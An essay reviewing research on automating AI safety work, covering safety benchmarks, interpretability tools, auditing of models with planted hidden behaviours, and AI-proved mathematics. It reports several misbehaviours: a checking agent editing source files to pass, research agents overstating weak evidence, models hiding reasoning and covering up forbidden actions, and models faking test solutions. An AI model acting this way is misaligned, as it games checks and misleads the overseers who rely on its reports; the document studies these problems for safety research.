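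The agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 0.4 instead of 0.5. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero.

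Using several benchmarks turned out to be important. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. The agents could see their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

With the full set of benchmarks, the agents did well on all ten problems. Their top method always improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and judges how another responds.

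Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who each had at least a year's experience in technical safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

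The researchers were at a serious disadvantage because they never saw any results. Chen and colleagues implemented each human idea as written, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A second try might have fixed some of these failures. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

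The check on general abilities covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but it had so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten still passed the check. Random error alone would rarely push all ten in the same direction. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, but here the measured task was safety and the quality that suffered was a capability, so what agents neglect depends on what people measure, not on whether the subject is safety.

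Beyond some point, higher scores also brought little or no further improvement in safety. In the Petri audits for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model got 7.5 out of 10. The winning method lowered this to 5.7, which was no better than the 5.4 from a method in the middle of the agents' ranking. For prompt injection, the winner was only slightly safer than the middle method. Chen and colleagues tested just four methods for each problem, so they can't say whether the gains stop or only become too small to detect.

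The approach may soon matter for commercial models. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score came from Petri audits rather than fixed benchmarks, so agents can work on any behaviour that an AI judge recognises. But a person still had to choose the ten behaviours to audit.

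Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some alignment failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. On these, agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would be slow, and researchers would need many. They therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, though not that it will stop improving.

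### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark is a poor guide for agents if any more capable model would do better on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does, a result discussed in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Agents that raised scores on such benchmarks might be doing capabilities research, and counting their work as safety research would overstate how much safety research was being done.

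Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems, they checked whether the remaining benchmarks that were meant to measure the same thing ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some pairs meant to measure bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content didn't agree at all. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another.

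BBQ, a popular test of social bias, shows how this can happen. A question might describe a man and a woman going to the gym together, then ask which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that picks the man may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at reasoning. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by BBQ accuracy, the ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

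Refusal benchmarks are an exception. Models that are good at refusing harmful requests tend to refuse too many harmless ones, so tests of these two behaviors can't both be measuring general capability. Desai and colleagues also caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that one is bad. Bias, for example, may be several different things, and two good tests could each measure a different one.

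The evidence on agents is similar but more limited. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that the three with broad coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found no link between these three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. With so few models, though, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, agreed well with a separate jailbreak test, so it seems to measure a real tendency to help with harmful requests, which is only one part of safety.

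Capability probably doesn't explain the August results. The agents were retraining a model of fixed size, its knowledge scores mostly stayed flat or rose slightly, and its instruction-following got worse. But that study used benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had inspected by hand, along with a hidden test and a separate audit. Developers who use agents to improve scores on whatever safety benchmarks are available can't expect the same results. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how they are built and in what their results show about risk.

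### Convergence on a few methods

Both Anthropic studies found that agents working in parallel tend to settle on the same ideas. In the April study, researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and measured how evenly the ideas were spread among them. Agents that chose their own starting points soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When each agent got a different, loosely worded direction, the ideas stayed varied and the agents reached higher scores sooner.

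The agents in the August study converged even more. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an influential 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On two other problems, though, the agents changed their main training method when an alternative did better.

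Different starting points didn't keep ideas varied in Chen and colleagues' experiment on jailbreaks. They gave each of five agents a different human idea and measured diversity by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when every method belongs to one family and 3 bits when the methods are spread evenly over eight. The team began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Every kind of team ended up near 0.4 bits, which is close to the entropy when ten of eleven methods belong to one family and the last belongs to another (0.44 bits).

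It isn't clear why assigned directions worked in April and not in August. The August agents received a detailed idea instead of a broad direction, and their instructions allowed them to abandon it once another approach was clearly better. A developer who wants lasting variety may therefore have to keep agents on separate directions throughout.

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing agents to be original by letting them test an idea only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse than the old one and hardly better than no training. This is weak evidence either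 way because it covers only two problems.

Convergence may do little harm when agents are working on one scored problem. Chen and colleagues found that teams with more varied ideas didn't get higher scores, and Zou and colleagues found a similar result on ordinary machine learning tasks. Convergence is more worrying when someone has to decide from all the research together whether a system is safe, because methods and tests that rely on the same idea can all fail for the same reason.

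### Tasks that people supervise badly

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with that decision. They call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people get it right even though they can't write down exact rules. Estimating the probability that a new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) is much harder to supervise.

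Such an estimate has to combine many pieces of research, and people can easily combine them wrongly even if each piece is sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that together they provide only as much evidence as one paper, the chance is still 1 in 3.

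Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make such mistakes harder to catch. Agents that share training data and weights will tend to make the same errors. Training them to satisfy human reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also begin to design their own metrics, and a hidden flaw in a metric would then affect all the research that optimises it.

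In their view, steering a body of research is also hard to supervise, because someone has to judge whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A pipeline could steer badly even if all its papers were correct, and nobody reading them one at a time would notice what was missing. Most fields eventually recover from poor steering, as physics did when experiments undermined the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. In alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only after a dangerous system has been released.

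The argument is mainly about misleading research, but misleading research can also lead companies to neglect other research. A company that wrongly believes its next model is safe has less reason to pay for work that might show otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment on automated safety assessments, and their evidence about current models comes mostly from simpler failures, such as cheating on coding tests. We therefore don't know how often automated safety assessments would contain these misleading errors.

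### Whether safety research is so different

Some people think the contrast with capabilities research is exaggerated. It is very hard to check whether safety research has reached its final goal, a safe system far more capable than people. But people can judge about as well as in other fields whether a safety paper is technically correct, whether it leads to further work, and whether a tool works under stated assumptions.

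Capabilities research has no final check either. A benchmark score can rise because test questions leaked into the training data, or because a method suits only that benchmark. Researchers can't be sure a technique is useful until other people have built on it. On this view, companies that want agents to do more than raise scores on narrow benchmarks will have to teach them to choose good questions and recognise good answers. If the companies succeed, the same agents should be able to do much more of safety research.

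Carlsmith makes a similar argument and adds two reasons for hope. Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, and models are far easier to inspect and rerun than biological cells. Agents that are good at experiments could also help with conceptual research by testing ways for people to supervise work they don't understand. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result in the field with help from an AI that has never seen the answer.

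This reply is convincing for number-go-up research and normal science, which together make up a lot of alignment work, but less convincing for conceptual research. Carlsmith points out that a capabilities team whose training run fails can usually try again, whereas a company that relies on a flawed safety case might not get a second chance. Companies may also start by automating everything that has a good metric, and learn to evaluate the rest only when their systems are already dangerous. Customers eventually tell a company that its model is less useful than the benchmarks suggested, but they can't report misbehavior that happens only when nobody is watching.

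The reply also covers only what agents will be able to do, which may differ from what companies ask them to do. The blog post *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* rates safety subfields separately on how easily people can check the results and how much incentive companies have to automate them. Research that deliberately creates misaligned models in order to study them gets 4 out of 5 for ease of checking but only 2 for incentive. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, gets 1 for both. The ratings are one person's guesses, but the distinction is useful because better evaluation methods would make results easier to check without giving companies more incentive to automate the research.

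### Safety's share of AI research

Safety's share of papers at leading machine learning conferences grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to the most recent estimate. For this estimate, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

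*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found similar growth in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Researchers chose most of these topics themselves, though, so the figures can serve as a baseline for automated pipelines but don't show which topics those pipelines would choose.

Conference counts also miss the large part of safety research that appears in blog posts, reports and workshop papers. Companies' own output is even harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found a falling share of safety work at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that it had left out a separate Anthropic site where much of the company's alignment research appears. They also noted that companies rarely publish research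 that improves their best models, so safety's share of publications could be much higher than its share of effort. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research computing power, for one week in July, is more direct evidence of effort.

Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of published safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of AI ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people, and 0.4% audit a system. Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers name. Some of the 93.8% may be normal science or conceptual work that also reports a metric, so the figure doesn't mean that agents could do nearly all safety research by hill-climbing.

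Some of the risks that people worry about most get very few papers. Silva and Oduro counted only 28, or 1.3% of safety papers, on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks and control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned). The count of three conferences included 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3%, perhaps because it covers 2026 and defines the categories differently.

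Agent foundations makes up between 1% and 2% of safety papers in both counts. Interpretability is the largest category in both, and in Silva and Oduro's count it has about 20 papers for every one on agent foundations. An AI agent that learns what safety research looks like from conference papers will therefore see a lot of interpretability and very little theory.

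## Interpretability research

Interpretability is the largest category of published safety papers, and agents can already do some of the work, so automated research is unlikely to neglect the whole field. The risk of neglect varies within the field, because researchers can score some kinds of explanation much more easily than others.

A good explanation of a network's internals is true, complete enough for its purpose, and useful. Researchers can partly test whether it is true by intervening on the network. Suppose someone claims that a *circuit*, a small set of components, lets a model recognise questions that have no answer. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers switch off those components and compare the damage with that from switching off random ones.

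*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that reported such a circuit. The explanation read well, but in the agent's own validation results, switching off the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. Failing this test is stronger evidence against the explanation than passing would have been for it, because removing a component can damage an ability that the component only supports, just as cutting the power silences a radio.

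Researchers can test whether an explanation is complete by keeping only the circuit and measuring how much of the ability survives. Another agent in the same study was explaining how a model chooses the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit it identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on its own the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Even with honest reporting, researchers have no agreed threshold for a complete explanation. A circuit that retained 90% might be fine for a study of grammar, but the missing 10% could be the important part if the question is whether a model is deceiving its users.

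How useful an explanation is depends on what someone wants to use it for, such as predicting a model's behaviour, changing it or finding a hidden goal. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

### Checking explanations by running the code

Bai and colleagues built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. The agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 written by people.

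More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence. These figures overstate the problem, because one failed item was enough and the items included needlessly repeated code. The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour on the agents' projects, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code.

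The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one examiner. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, but Bai and colleagues mostly fixed this with stricter instructions. Still, checks like these could stop a pipeline from publishing many false explanations, including the two above. They would help less with choosing between two explanations that both pass, or deciding whether either is worth having.

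### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers often seem to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ constant + z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, called a *feature*, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. Many of the resulting features match recognisable concepts. For example, one might be active on Portuguese text.

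Reconstruction and sparsity are easy to measure, so SAEs are convenient for hill-climbing. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the SAE agents' primary objective is to improve the trade-off between the two. The task adds some sensible conditions, such as preserving the language model's behaviour and showing the improvement in two model families. But an SAE could meet all of them without its features being any easier to understand.

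Researchers have tried to measure that more directly, with mixed success. They don't know a language model's true features, so they rely on proxies, many of them collected in a test suite called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these proxies and found that scores on two could worsen as an SAE was trained. On several measures, which of four similar SAEs scored best changed each time they were retrained with a different random seed. No measure distinguished SAEs as clearly as plain reconstruction error did. A developer who wants a reliable score therefore has good reason to choose reconstruction error, although it reveals little about whether anyone could understand the features.

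Even an SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations can look much better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activations with the reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers mostly reported this drop in performance on a scale that made it look small. Newer SAEs may do better, but anyone who scores completeness still has to choose a scale.

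### SAEScientist-Bench

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents could use an existing SAE to find the feature for a given concept. Each of the 20 tasks named a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filing or clinical symptoms, and one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The agent wrote its own test texts, saw which of the 131,072 features they activated, and submitted one feature. Experts had picked the reference answers from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features.

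Three of the ten agents ran on Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and three on OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna). The other four ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6. Each agent's overall score was the plain average of three others:

- *Rank* measures how prominent the feature is, compared with the rest of the dictionary, on texts that express the concept. It equals 100 × 2e / (a + e), where e is the average position of the experts' feature and a is that of the agent's. If the experts' feature came 10th on average and the agent's came 30th, the agent would score 50.
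- *Selectivity* measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including misleading ones such as English text about Portuguese.
- *Steering* measures what happens when someone adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing. An AI judge rates how strongly the reply expresses the concept. The score is the gain over an unmodified model or a random direction, whichever does better.

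| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents nearly matched the experts on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that interpretability alone is "an insufficient proxy for steering utility", meaning that a feature can have an accurate label and still have little effect when someone amplifies it. The experts' results support this, since their features separated the texts almost perfectly but scored only 57.8 for steering.

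A useful feature can also get a low overall score. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). But it activated weakly, so its rank score was about 4 and its overall score was 64, against 95 for the experts' feature. A pipeline that selected features by overall score would rank this one far too low if the goal were steering.

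Agents sometimes designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for the concept "cat" after finding that it responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. But for the concept "Portuguese", it submitted a feature that had been more active on an English translation than on the Portuguese original. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes. In every task, though, the agent received the concept in advance and had to answer with a single feature, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can decide what to look for.

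### Planting the answer

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and test who finds it, which gives them a known answer to check against. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering users, making up citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each copy learned one behaviour, either from example conversations or from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models across all the combinations.

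An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times on each model with each set. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target model to continue.

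Tools that examine a model's internals were less effective. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added little in any group. One method of steering models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the agent followed false leads when the steered models confessed to misconduct they had not learned.

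An SAE sometimes helped a lot. When the agent investigated a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised its successes from 1 run in 16 to 8. In another case, the SAE revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which strongly suggested that the model was faking solutions to pass tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. A tool can therefore score low because the agent used it badly, as well as because the tool itself is of little use.

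When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an audit should find, so they can score hundreds of audits automatically and repeat them whenever a new tool appears. Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they have learned the answer. AI agents can improve their scores on a test like this by trial and error, so auditing research should grow.

The score also leaves a lot out. Narrow training tends to leave readable traces, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can make nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without penalty, although false accusations would waste investigators' time in a real audit. It can also name a behaviour without explaining what causes it. That is fine for catching bad models, but a pipeline that chose research by this score would put most of its effort into clever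 prompting and very little into studying model internals.

### Two teams change their priorities

People also move towards more tractable goals without any automated filter. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

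Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are working better. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitoring, though not as a primary line of defence. But much of Lindsey's case is about how much the work is needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Looking inside a model becomes more urgent if its output reveals less about what it is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

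These are good reasons, and the first shows a problem with selecting tools by AuditBench scores. Prompting beats internal tools on the AuditBench models today, but a pipeline that dropped internal tools for that reason might need them later, when more of a model's reasoning is hidden.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing research on objective proxy tasks connected to concrete safety goals. The team still allows curiosity-driven work, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends limiting the time spent on it, validating it on a proxy task, and starting with simple methods such as prompting.

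A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this change makes interpretability compete with methods that require less work. Researchers then keep the work that beats prompting, which may not be the work that improves understanding. The post also warns that a tool for turning activations into text can report thoughts the model never had. The objection is strongest for work that might take ten years to produce useful results. It is weaker for a method that people have improved for years without finding a use for it, and a proxy task is a reasonable way to detect that problem. Neither team has entirely stopped doing basic research, and neither announcement shows how much effort moved. But once people have chosen the proxy tasks, agents can do much of the remaining work, so the change will probably make these teams' research easier to automate.

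### Labels, circuits and new units

Agents are likely to expand three kinds of interpretability research: labelling features and testing the labels on new text, looking for circuits and running ablations while other agents check the code, and auditing models for planted behaviours. Labelling already happens on a large scale. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced a release covering 8.6 million neurons (the individual units of a network) and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

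All of this assumes that someone has decided what to label. Many researchers adopted SAEs because they believed in *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata had helped find the example that introduced the idea, in which an image model seemed to store a car among neurons for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. The paper re-examines that example and reports that "nothing reads that combination". It also reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an old image model made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

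If this is right, researchers can study neurons without first training an SAE. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it holds for their unpublished designs. An agent whose objective is to build a better SAE would get no credit for finding that SAEs are unnecessary.

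Agents became useful again once people had chosen neurons as the unit of study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents experiment on neurons in a language model and describe what each neuron did. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than the near misses in SAEScientist-Bench. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and simulated its activity from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

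The descriptions therefore have scores, and agents can improve them. The choice between neurons and features is harder to score, because each has its own tests and people disagree about what counts as one concept. Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main function, but warns against optimising any such "cleanliness" number. Agents could still help with this rethinking by retracing the famous circuits the field relies on, which takes patience more than a new metric. Somebody would have to ask them to, because agents that hill-climb on a metric get no credit for replication.

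## Theory: proofs that can be checked and ideas that cannot

Automated AI research is unlikely to neglect theory as a whole, although theory looks like the most exposed of the three directions. Theorists spend much of their time proving theorems, and a computer can check a proof almost perfectly. In 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The risk of neglect is greater for the work before and after a proof, such as finding a question worth asking or explaining why the answer is true. No quick experiment can show whether a new definition will be useful, for example.

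### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. The software reduces each proof to elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Anyone who trusts the kernel can rely on the theorem without reading the proof, and a second kernel can check the proof for those who doubt the first. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt an OpenAI proof about matrix multiplication from its source files and ran it through two kernels written in different programming languages. Both accepted the proof.

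The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Suppose someone mistakenly defines "even number" so that only 2 qualifies. Lean will then accept a proof that every even number is prime. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still have to compare the formal statements with the originals. This is usually much easier than checking a proof because the statement is much shorter.

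Checking a proof is a nearly perfect test of correctness, but the result is only pass or fail. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 passes just as a proof of a great conjecture does. A pipeline therefore needs another way to decide which theorems are worth proving, and so far it has mostly been able to rely on how famous the problem is.

### Famous, exactly stated questions

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI's announcement (2026) quotes a book that calls the problem possibly the best known in combinatorial geometry, and the simplest to explain. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI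 announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot.

Another OpenAI proof, released in November, settled how quickly two large matrices, or square tables of numbers, can be multiplied. Maier (2026) recounts the history in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The obvious method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n tables. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to reach 2.

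The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In October OpenAI released a proof that methods with this exponent exist, and the November paper proved that no method can do better. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.25 is a billion and n² is 100 million. Any method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions at that size. The November proof works by contradiction, using networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A faster way to multiply matrices would let someone compress these networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

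In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also matches the ordinary sphere smoothly, without creases. A single counterexample disproves it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one. The accompanying papers describe infinitely many. Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* had already listed the problem with a program that could verify one kind of counterexample, a pair of knots with certain properties.

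All three problems had exact statements, and mathematicians had long agreed that the answers would matter. Most of OpenAI's other results in theoretical computer science seem similar. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of the company's results in the field as of early October. Judging by their titles, most settle a known conjecture or improve a known bound.

So people had already done the unscored part by stating the questions, arguing about them for decades and noticing which failed attempts led to something useful. Pipelines can work on these questions using little computing power. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in its October release took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Checking proofs does not add new questions to the ones people have supplied.

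### What a checked proof leaves out

A correct answer can come without an explanation. The Jacobian conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can always be reversed if it never flattens space around any point. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts that Stephen Smale put the conjecture on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. In July the mathematician Alpöge, using the AI model Fable, found a three-dimensional function that meets the condition but sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the function fits in a single social media post and that other mathematicians could easily verify it. But the formula doesn't show why such functions exist in three dimensions, or whether one exists in two, where the conjecture is still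 open.

It can take years to learn how useful a definition is. OpenAI gave two proofs of the December result, and one of them uses "lasagna modules", which extract algebraic information about a four-dimensional space from surfaces and links inside it. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that these modules come from earlier work with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, published in a journal in 2022. Someone with enough patience could have checked every theorem in that paper with Lean, but no program could have shown that the definition would help settle a famous conjecture four years later. The definition wasn't strictly necessary, since the other proof, the one checked in Lean, uses different tools. But a pipeline that chose research by the number of famous problems it solved would have had no reason to fund work on lasagna modules in 2022.

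A failed proof can be valuable too. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, starting with cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18 and 24, and a third time gives 6 and 6. Gowers worked out that repeated differences of nth powers always reach a constant, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A proof checker would have scored the attempt on Fermat's theorem as a failure, and it cannot record that the attempt led to something interesting.

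### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration objecting to how AI companies use famous problems. One of them, Tao (2026), published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields and could improve mathematical understanding. But they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and argue that companies harm mathematics by treating the problems as a benchmark.

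This is Goodhart's law applied to proofs. Solving a famous problem was good evidence of a new insight, because a person could hardly do it without one. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument until it was fit for a textbook. If a company can produce solutions without new insight, or faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems becomes a worse measure of understanding. Fortnow's selection alone, which also includes combinatorics, logic and related subjects, contains 188 papers. A seminar that studied one a week would need more than three and a half years to cover them.

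The medallists also warn that mass-producing true or false statements could "destroy fertile ground", partly because students develop their skills on unsolved problems. That would be absolute neglect, since people would understand less new mathematics even as the number of theorems grew. The signatories are well placed to say what mathematics is for, but they don't measure whether understanding has declined. More than 7,000 people signed within a week, which suggests that many mathematicians share the worry.

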